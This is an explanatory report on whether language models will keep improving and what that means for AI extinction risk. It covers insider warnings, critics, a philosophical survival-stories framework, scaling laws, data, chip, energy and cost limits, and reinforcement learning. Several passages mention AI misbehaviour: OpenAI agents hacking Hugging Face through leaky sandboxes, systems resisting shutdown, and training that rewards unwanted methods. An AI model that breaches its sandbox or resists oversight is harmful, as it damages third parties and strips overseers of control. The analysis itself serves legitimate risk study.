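# Whether large language models can become much more capable, and what that means for the risk of human extinction

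## The two claims behind the extinction argument

The argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction rests on two claims. The capability claim is that AI systems, especially language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, will become much more capable than the systems of late 2026. The harm claim is that such systems would cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Specialists have debated both claims for about two decades. The argument reached the general public in September 2026 because people who build these systems began to say openly that their work could kill everyone.

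Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Two researchers still at Anthropic backed him the same night, in posts reproduced in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (the work of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%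 and said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on overseeing AI, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. A week later, Bilal Chughtai, an engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July, gave a similar warning, according to Jamaica Observer's *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026).

Critics responded quickly, with different objections. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot do it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but that nobody has carefully explained how it would lead to every human's death. Ball,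 in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objected that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else.

Newport disputes the capability claim, and Marcus mostly disputes the harm claim. Ball objects to who tells the story, which doesn't affect either claim, since a company can profit from a true warning. The critics also disagree about whether the companies do profit. Marcus thinks every round of alarm brings in more investment, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, calls the alarm the worst marketing campaign imaginable, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

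Marcus grants that Coxon can testify to what his colleagues think, but doubts that they know much about how the world works outside their technical field. VandeHei and Allen concede that nobody can check such vague warnings, but point out that insiders see models the public has not seen. Together, these points suggest that the insiders' testimony is some evidence about how fast the models are improving, but much weaker evidence about whether a far more capable system would cause human extinction.

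### What a language model is

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, often thousands of times.

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text and score its prediction of each next token. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave that token 50%, and about 0.11 if the model gave it 90%. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this step over trillions of tokens. The model learns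 grammar and chemistry to the extent that they help it predict the next token, without anyone programming them in. People disagree about whether this amounts to understanding. LeCun, whom Gamble interviewed in *AI for the Real World*, holds that systems built to predict tokens have no understanding of the world.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is a different skill from doing what somebody wants. Developers therefore follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and they adjust it towards the attempts that score well. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and developers adjust the model towards the preferred one. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do the scoring by checking the final answer or running the code against tests. Pretraining keeps a model fairly close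 to what people have written, but reinforcement learning reinforces any method that scores well, including methods that no person wrote down and some that no developer wanted.

The last ingredient is an ordinary program, often known as a harness, that engineers wrap around the model. It gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. When the model writes a command, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is finished. Together, the model and harness form an agent, which uses text prediction to do things like edit files and break into computers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an experiment. According to Newport, the agents were a fairly common technology, but OpenAI had added dangerous features and removed restrictions. LeCun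 told Forlini that the agents did exactly what their makers had asked, inside "sandboxes" (sealed-off test environments) that leaked.

### The argument and the four ways it can fail

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne reduce the extinction argument to two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Most writing on the subject tries to describe how the destruction would happen, but they ask how humanity would survive, and find four main ways. In two of them, AI plateaus before it becomes dangerous, so the first premise fails. In the other two, AI becomes extremely powerful but humanity survives anyway, so the second premise fails. Any one of the four is enough for humanity to survive. The philosophers compare them to layers of Swiss cheese, which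 let disaster through only where the holes line up. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the safeguards would tend to fail together.

In a *technical plateau*, the science turns out to be too hard. One argument for this is that superintelligence makes no sense, because intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities with no single quantity to increase. Cappelen and colleagues reply with a point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a mind with ordinary human thoughts running a trillion times faster would surely count as superintelligent. They also deny that the danger requires superintelligence. Millions of AI systems of roughly human ability might be enough if they controlled weapons and large parts of the economy. Other objections are that language models cannot learn to plan, or will run out of human text to learn from. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these problems may matter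 for the next few decades rather than the next few millennia. That reply depends on their decision to consider a period of a few thousand years, so it does little against a critic who only denies that the present approach will produce anything dangerous by 2030.

A *cultural plateau* is a ban that would have to last for those thousands of years. It could cover only systems stronger than today's, or extend to all machine learning or to the chips on which developers train large models. Such a ban is hard to achieve because people disagree about the danger, governments and companies want the benefits, and each competitor that stops leaves the others racing. To illustrate the disagreement, the paper quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying in an earlier interview that there was no emergency, only a line on a graph. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for AI companies to pace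 their development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were also asking for a slowdown or pause, as Siegler (2026) describes in *AI's "No Fate" Future*. These calls are a real change in what the leading companies say, but they are still far from a ban that binds every country.

Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might lead to a ban, much as the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships. The accident would have to be clearly the AI's fault, and one that a small fix could not have prevented. They expect people to blame human error whenever possible. The reaction to the Hugging Face hack fits that expectation fairly well. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable", and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, held OpenAI's management responsible. LeCun and Bessent may be right about the cause, but an accident that everyone blames on bad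 management gives people little reason to ban the technology.

The third survival story is *alignment*, in which powerful systems have aims that do not lead them to destroy us. The systems need not be good or even helpful. An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics and left people alone would qualify. The authors doubt that even this will happen by default, because companies want AI workers that pursue the company's success against its rivals, and because almost any aim brings a system into competition with people over resources and control. Market pressure also works against indifferent systems. If a laboratory built an AI that left for space and ignored the Earth, its engineers would go back to work on one they could use. The authors also doubt that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from human judges will scale to systems of this kind.

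The remaining possibility is *oversight*, in which some powerful systems do have dangerous aims, but people reliably detect and disable them. Researchers are working on lie detectors that read a model's internal states, and on shutdown mechanisms that a system would not resist. The difficulty is that these safeguards must keep working for a very long time. With a 0.1% chance of a fatal lapse each year, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. AI could help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect danger and safety to grow at uneven rates, with dangerous periods whenever safety lags. They also expect developers whose systems have behaved well so far to build stronger ones, which would increase the risk.

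The survival stories paper acknowledges that its framing shifts the burden of proof to the sceptic, who now has to explain how humanity survives. Marcus wants to shift it back. He writes that even granting a superintelligence with a motive, somebody still has to think through how the two would lead to the complete annihilation of the species. Neither side can settle the dispute by demanding an explanation from the other, but the exchange does expose a problem with how the two-premise argument defines its terms. The paper defines "extremely powerful" as having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. On that definition, Marcus's doubt that even a brilliant and hostile machine could kill everyone is a doubt about the first premise. If capability instead means skill at cognitive tasks, as it does when people compare models, his doubt is about the harm claim. The second usage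 is clearer because it separates how well a system scores on reasoning tests from what it could do to the world.

### What counts as the end

"Destroy humanity" also covers several outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four: extinction, in which nobody is left; near-extinction, in which the population falls drastically for thousands of years; loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives; and loss of control, in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of freedom in private. They count only the first three as existential risks. In one of their survival stories, AI seizes the Earth and keeps humanity in a sort of wildlife refuge.

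The harm claim stated at the outset is wider because it includes any permanent loss of human control. Someone who thinks the refuge is likely would accept the harm claim and still expect humanity to survive in the philosophers' sense. An estimate for "all humans dead", which is what Hubinger gave, should be lower than the same person's estimate for extinction or lasting subjection. Both definitions exclude lesser catastrophes. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on as they are, and people could still recover from such damage, however severe, and change course.

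### Four questions about capability

Someone who denies the capability claim, that AI is heading for superintelligence, may be answering any of four questions: whether language models can reach it through scale alone (more parameters, data and computing power), whether they can reach it with new methods added, whether any AI can reach it, and how soon.

Few of the people quoted so far think scale alone will be enough, and Newport says it will not be nearly enough. A speaker at the World Science Festival argued that most of the progress of the past couple of years has come from the harness, the software around the model, such as loops and Python interpreters. The speaker took this as a sign that the scaling hypothesis had failed. That may be true, but the same observation counts in favour of language models with new methods added, because someone worried about what an agent can do has the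 same reason to worry whether the ability comes from the model or the harness. The speaker's better objection is that these additions are unreliable, and reliability can be measured.

LeCun's position shows why the question about any AI has to be kept separate from the question about language models. He grants that language models are useful but rejects the idea that they lead to human-level intelligence. According to Brown University (2026), he sees the approach as essentially a dead end, and his new company is pursuing "world models" that learn from images, video and other data besides text. Yet he has also said that human-level AI could arrive by some such route within five to ten years (Digital Watch, *Steering the future of AI*). If he is right about both, the failure of language models would delay human-level AI very little. Newport is more doubtful. He does not know whether superintelligent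 machines are possible, and he thinks that if they are, many key innovations are still missing.

The participants also talk past each other about timing. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, and Cappelen and his co-authors of millennia. Marcus rejects extinction by 2030 in his headline but allows in his text that superintelligence will probably come. He and Coxon do disagree about 2030, but if that year passed safely, the philosophers' argument would still stand, because it allows thousands of years for the danger to arrive.

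### Who accepts which claim

Hubinger accepts both claims. He expects AI systems that nobody has a plan to align, and he thinks they could kill everyone. Marcus accepts the capability claim in the long run but doubts the harm claim. LeCun rejects both claims for language models, but he expects other kinds of AI to reach human level, with guardrails built into their objectives. He told Forlini that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

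The remaining position is that a superintelligence would destroy us but nobody will manage to build one. The two claims are consistent, but anyone who holds both is relying on AI progress levelling off. Newport's essay is compatible with this position, though he doesn't commit to it, since he never says what a superintelligence would do. His reassurance about extinction therefore depends entirely on his being right about the technology. Marcus's main objection, by contrast, would stand even if he were wrong about how fast the models improve.

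## What more data and computing power buy, and how much of each is left

Whether scale alone could be enough depends first on scaling laws. Researchers have repeatedly found that when developers give a language model more parameters and more text, its errors in predicting the next token shrink along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to this curve. Developers can fit it using small, cheap models and then use it to predict a large model's errors.

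### The formula

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls predictably as the model grows. They advised anyone with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly followed this advice, and by 2021 the largest models had hundreds of billions of parameters, but most were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

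Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that these models had been trained on far too little text. They trained over 400 models of different sizes and found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, using about the same compute as an earlier model called Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Part of the disagreement with Kaplan came from how his team had set up its training runs, which made models trained on less text perform worse than they could have. Other researchers later traced more of it to details such as which parameters Kaplan's team had counted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews that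 work and finds that the advice to increase parameters and text in equal proportion holds up well.

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants that the researchers chose to fit their measurements. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The term *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from having read a limited amount of text. These last two terms make up the reducible loss, which is the part that scale can remove. The values published in 2022 were:

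*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters, which makes the second term about 0.084, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes the third about 0.163. Its reducible loss is therefore about 0.25. Multiplying both the parameters and the text by ten shrinks these terms to about 0.038 and 0.086, and the reducible loss to about 0.12. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much compute. The total loss falls from 1.94 to 1.81, so the geometric average of the probability the model gives the right token rises from about 14% to about 16%.

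The constants have since changed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the 2022 formula fitted them badly. The software that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had made the fit worse. The flawed formula implied about 70 tokens of text for every parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected one brings the figure back to about 20:

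*L* = 1.817 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366

With these values, the same hundredfold increase in compute again cuts the reducible loss roughly in half, from about 0.16 to 0.07. But the loss that no amount of scale can remove is higher than Hoffmann's team estimated.

Both formulas become less reliable the further they are extended. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that fit the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. They then extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the data set, the most and least optimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Poor fitting explains only some of that spread. In a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about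 75. A scaling law is therefore a good guide to the next model but a poor one after several more rounds of growth, whether it is used to forecast superintelligence or a halt in progress.

### Why a lower loss does not translate directly into ability

A lower loss matters because of the abilities that come with it, which the formula doesn't predict. Even a small drop, such as from 1.94 to 1.81, can reflect a large gain in ability, because the loss is an average over every token in the text and most tokens are easy. Any decent model can finish "on the other" with "hand". The tokens that require algebra or following a legal argument are rare, so a model can get much better at them while the average barely moves. By the 2022 formula, Chinchilla's loss should have been less than 3% below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens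 of academic subjects.

Long tasks can magnify small improvements too. Suppose a task has a hundred steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90%. The second model makes a tenth as many mistakes per step, but its users may think it works in a fundamentally different way.

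But a model can also lower its loss by memorising more football results, without getting better at planning. Reinforcement learning can raise ability while the pretraining loss stays the same. The scaling law therefore predicts only that larger models trained on more text will predict text better. It doesn't specify a loss at which a model could run a company or design a weapon, but it also gives no reason to think that such a loss doesn't exist.

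### Do small exponents mean a wall?

The strongest mathematical case against scaling rests on how small the exponents are. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) uses a simpler version of the law, *L* = *A*/*N*^α, with no irreducible part. The exponents for language models in this version are typically between 0.05 and 0.10. Halving the loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the resources at an exponent of 0.1, and about a million times at 0.05. Common methods for solving equations on a grid have an exponent of about 2, so halving their error takes only 1.4 times the resources. Succi and colleagues grant that there is no strict wall, since more data still reduces the loss, but they conclude that continuing would take an unsustainable amount of energy.

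They also offer a reason for the small exponents. If you approximate a smooth surface with small flat tiles, halving the width of each tile cuts the squared error by a factor of about 16. But if the surface has *d* dimensions, this takes 2^*d* times as many tiles, so the exponent is 4/*d*. Succi and colleagues put the number of independent dimensions in a language model's data at around 100, which gives an exponent of 0.04. Data with more than 40 dimensions gives an exponent below 0.1. If this explanation is right, the exponents are small because language is complex, and better engineering will not make them larger.

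One objection to the simple law is that it leaves out *E*. With *E* included, the exponents come out at about a third, as in the Chinchilla formulas. Succi and colleagues reply that this makes little difference for large models, because most of the remaining loss is then irreducible and the total hardly moves. Their arithmetic is correct, but it counts the unpredictability of text as the model's error. About 1.69 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 would remain even for a perfect predictor, so no model could halve the total. The reducible loss is a fairer target, though by the Chinchilla formula each halving of it still takes about 100 times as much compute.

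Whether the need for such large increases in inputs stops progress depends on how fast developers can make them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years, and even Succi's factor of 1,024 takes a little over four. Even with a small exponent, scale produces steady improvement as long as the inputs grow exponentially, but that improvement stops if the inputs stop growing.

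The fivefold figure describes the largest training runs, which don't always produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Models improved a good deal in that period, so something besides larger training runs was improving them.

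### Better algorithms

This is partly because developers learned to get more out of each unit of compute. A training method that reaches a given score with a third of the compute has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. Researchers multiply the gain from better methods by the gain from more chips and call the result effective compute.

Estimates of the efficiency gain vary widely. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This is a gain of a little under threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures alongside this one, a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei and an estimate of about threefold from open models. A later Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives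 a best guess of about tenfold a year once all training is included, with a range from 2 to 50. The highest of these estimates, about 60-fold, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing level of ability. A developer that is catching up can copy methods and train on the leading models' output, so this rate is weaker evidence of how fast the frontier can move.

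If we use the modest estimate of threefold, effective compute has been growing about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold increase that halves the reducible loss takes less than two years.

However, this calculation may be wrong to treat algorithms and compute as separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments that tested individual innovations from the past decade. Most gave small gains that were the same at any scale and together came to less than a factor of ten. The large gains came from two changes whose value grew with compute. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was Chinchilla's rebalancing of parameters and text. According to the later Epoch AI essay, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM in a very small run and 26 times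 less in a run thirty times larger. Extrapolated to modern scale, the combined gain is more than 20,000-fold.

That last number comes from extrapolating the results over about five orders of magnitude, so it deserves little trust. But if the pattern is even roughly right, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from a few old ideas that helped more as the runs grew. Slower growth in compute would then slow the measured progress in algorithms too. The Epoch AI essay gives a second explanation, that much of the gain may come from better data, since developers now filter, rewrite and target their training text far more carefully than they did in 2019. Those gains depend less on ever larger runs. The essay uses this to explain why models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it is the more convincing account of the recent past.

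### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text good enough to train on, after allowing for some repetition, and expected language models to use it up between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's summary of the same work gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, said in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that the data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year while training sets were growing by 200%. With training sets tripling every year, 1,000 trillion tokens would last only about two years longer than 100 trillion.

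As a rough check, the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter would match 300 trillion tokens to a model of 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations to train. The largest run known to Epoch AI before GPT-6 was xAI's Grok 4 of 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The text would therefore suffice for a run about fifty times larger. If training compute grew fivefold a year, runs would reach that size around the start of 2028. Using the ends of the range instead would move that date to 2026 or 2029. Developers who train small models on extra text, to make them cheaper to use, would run out sooner. Text is the input most likely to run short first, and the biggest developers may already be running short of it.

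If developers ran out of human text, the part of the loss that comes from limited text would stop falling. With 300 trillion tokens, that part would be about 0.04 on the 2022 formula and 0.01 on the corrected one, compared with 0.16 and 0.08 for Chinchilla. If the formulas hold for that much text, which is doubtful, developers would run out at about the point where models could learn little more from next-token prediction on human text.

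Developers can train a model on the same text more than once, but the benefit is limited. Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, review earlier studies in which a few passes over the same data were useful, but the benefit then dropped sharply and too many passes could do harm. In their own experiment, a model with only 2.4 million adjustable parameters needed about 30% of the training data to reach about 90% of the accuracy it achieved with all of it. Because the model was so small, the exact figures are weak evidence about frontier systems.

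Developers also can't always save compute by training an old model on new text. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) pretrained models in two stages, in more than 450 runs. The longer the first stage had lasted, the more slowly the loss fell in the second. A developer with a heavily trained model may therefore have to pay to train a new one from scratch to get the full benefit of new text.

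The other way to get more text is to have models write it. Early results were poor. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reported that OpenAI had trained its next model, Orion, partly on this synthetic text and found that it made Orion too much like earlier models. But the Epoch AI essay includes synthetic data among the reasons efficiency has improved so fast. In one early example, researchers trained a small model, DistilBERT, to imitate a larger one. It kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% of the compute.

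These results are reasonably consistent. Imitation can cheaply pass on what a model can already do, but it is a poor way to exceed it. To get new ability from synthetic data, a developer needs some way to separate good output from bad, such as a program that checks whether a proof or code works. The shortage of human text matters much less where such checks exist, but it could start to matter about now in subjects where only a person can judge the answer.

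### Chips

The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute has grown fivefold a year. Developers have only a few ways to keep increasing training compute faster than the chip supply grows, and each has a limit.

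One way for AI companies to get more computing power is to take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the supply of chips. Most chips still belong to others, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, so this can go on for a while. But within a few years, the top companies may hold so much of the total that their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production.

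Another is to let each training run last longer. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, yearly growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

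If training compute eventually grew no faster than the chip supply, a hundredfold increase would take five years instead of three. Growth would slow markedly but not level off. The slowdown could begin around 2027 or 2028 and would probably be gradual.

Large data centres take about two years to build, so most of those that will train the models of 2028 are already being built or planned. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 newer chips, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports plans to bring 400,000 online next.

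### Electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). In April 2026 the agency expected this to reach 950 by 2030, as Eco-Business reported in *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. That would be around 3% of the global total. AI is driving much of the growth. Electricity use rose 17% in 2025 across all data centres and 50% in those focused on AI, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

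The world has enough electricity for even a very large training run. A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year uses about 9 terawatt-hours, which is less than 1% of the IEA's figure for 2030. Getting that much power to one place is harder, and can delay a particular project today. Developers can ease the problem by building their own power plants or by spreading a run over several sites, which makes the run somewhat less efficient.

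The IEA's forecast is harder to reconcile with the growth in chips. In April the agency expected AI's electricity use to triple by 2030, according to w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). If computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year over the same five years, it would increase almost a hundredfold. Both could happen only if computing per unit of electricity doubled every year. More likely, either the IEA has underestimated demand or the growth in chips will slow before 2030. In the second case, electricity would limit the whole industry towards the end of the decade, not just individual sites.

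### Money

The cost of training a frontier model has been rising about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million in 2025. If that trend continues, a frontier training run would cost about $6 billion in 2027, $21 billion in 2028 and $260 billion in 2030. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, a rate of about $40 billion a year, so a company that keeps growing could afford the 2028 run. But the 2030 run would cost about a quarter of total investment in AI infrastructure, which is approaching $1 trillion a year.

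Epoch AI nonetheless thinks that the main trends can continue through 2030. This is possible if AI revenue grows fast enough to pay for it, which depends partly on how useful the models become. A model that did the work of many employees could justify spending that looks absurd today, but a run of disappointing models could make investors pull back well before 2030. It is therefore harder to predict when money will run short than when any other input will, and money is the only input that could suddenly become scarce because people changed their minds.

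### Did pretraining stall in 2024 and 2025?

Many people thought scaling had already failed. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* collects accounts from employees at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, who told reporters in late 2024 that their next models were falling short of expectations. A quarter of the way through training, OpenAI's Orion had matched GPT-4, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini was improving more slowly than planned, and Anthropic had delayed its largest model. Sam Altman answered, "There is no wall." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, thought the age of scaling was over and researchers were back to looking for new ideas.

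OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model, but Josh You of Epoch AI told the news site Transformer that OpenAI probably thought it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed six months later. Epoch AI's estimates suggest OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier generations of GPT had each used about a hundred times more than the one before. From outside, it looked as though OpenAI had tried a larger model, found it didn't work and given up.

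The other explanation is that compute had not increased as much as expected. GPT-4.5 used only about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, but people were comparing its gains with those from earlier hundredfold increases. By the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase, split evenly between parameters and text, removes less than a third of the reducible loss, while a hundredfold increase removes half. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow tested this explanation by using eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had released within a few months of one another, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as that trend predicted, or slightly better. The test assumes that models from two different companies follow the same trend, but it is direct evidence against the claim that GPT-4.5 performed worse than its compute predicted.

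OpenAI also lacked the chips for a full step. You estimated that it had around 500,000 at the start of 2025 and that a run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would have needed about 800,000 for months. The company also needed many of its chips to serve users and run experiments. New reinforcement learning methods had made it possible to match an expensive model with much less pretraining, so for about a year it made sense to spend on those methods first.

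The two explanations led to different forecasts. If larger runs were no longer worthwhile, developers would have had little reason to return to them once the chips arrived. In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that they would return, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. A year later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it said came from its largest training run ever, at its new site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets" on pretraining as well as on reinforcement learning. The model scored much higher than its predecessor on several hard tests, including 58% against 37% on Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks at a computer's command line.

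Astra's success is strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI had abandoned large runs because they had stopped working. It is weaker evidence that pretraining caused the improvement, because OpenAI increased several things at once and has not published a comparison that separates them. On one broad index of benchmarks in the same announcement, Astra scored 61.2 and its predecessor 60.9. OpenAI probably paused large pretraining runs because chips were scarce and reinforcement learning was cheaper, and pretraining probably still delivers gains of about the size the scaling laws predict. Those gains were never large for each extra dollar, so developers looked for other ways to improve their models.

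## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as further ways to improve

The most productive of these other ways has been reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI announced its first model trained this way, o1, in September 2024. It was a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers can improve a reasoning model without giving it more text to read, either by training it for longer on checkable problems or by letting it work for longer on each question.

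### How a model learns to reason

Training starts with a pretrained model and many problems with known answers or automatic tests. The model writes, say, 16 attempts at one problem. The attempts differ because the program running the model picks each token partly at random. A checker gives each attempt a score of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A common method called GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average for the group. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The algorithm rescales these numbers and uses them to adjust the model's parameters, making every token in the correct attempts slightly more probable and every token in the wrong ones slightly less probable. Then it moves on to the next problem.

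A model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning without being shown how. Attempts that happen to split a problem into parts or recheck earlier steps succeed more often, so training reinforces those habits and the model's reasoning grows longer. Longer reasoning helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. It can spread a hard calculation over thousands of tokens and refer back to the intermediate results it has written down.

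The method has two weaknesses. An attempt thousands of tokens long gets only one score, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token. And if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so it must already solve a problem occasionally before training on it can help.

### Spending more compute on each answer

Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering. The simplest way to use more of it is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning. Another is to run the model several times on the same question. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and more than a 99% chance in a hundred. Repeated attempts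 are useful only if somebody can tell which one is right. Developers can also run many agents at once and let them divide the work or share what they find.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the gains from increasing inference compute with those from increasing reinforcement learning compute. He used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, and the line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Matching the gain from 100 times the inference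 compute would therefore take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

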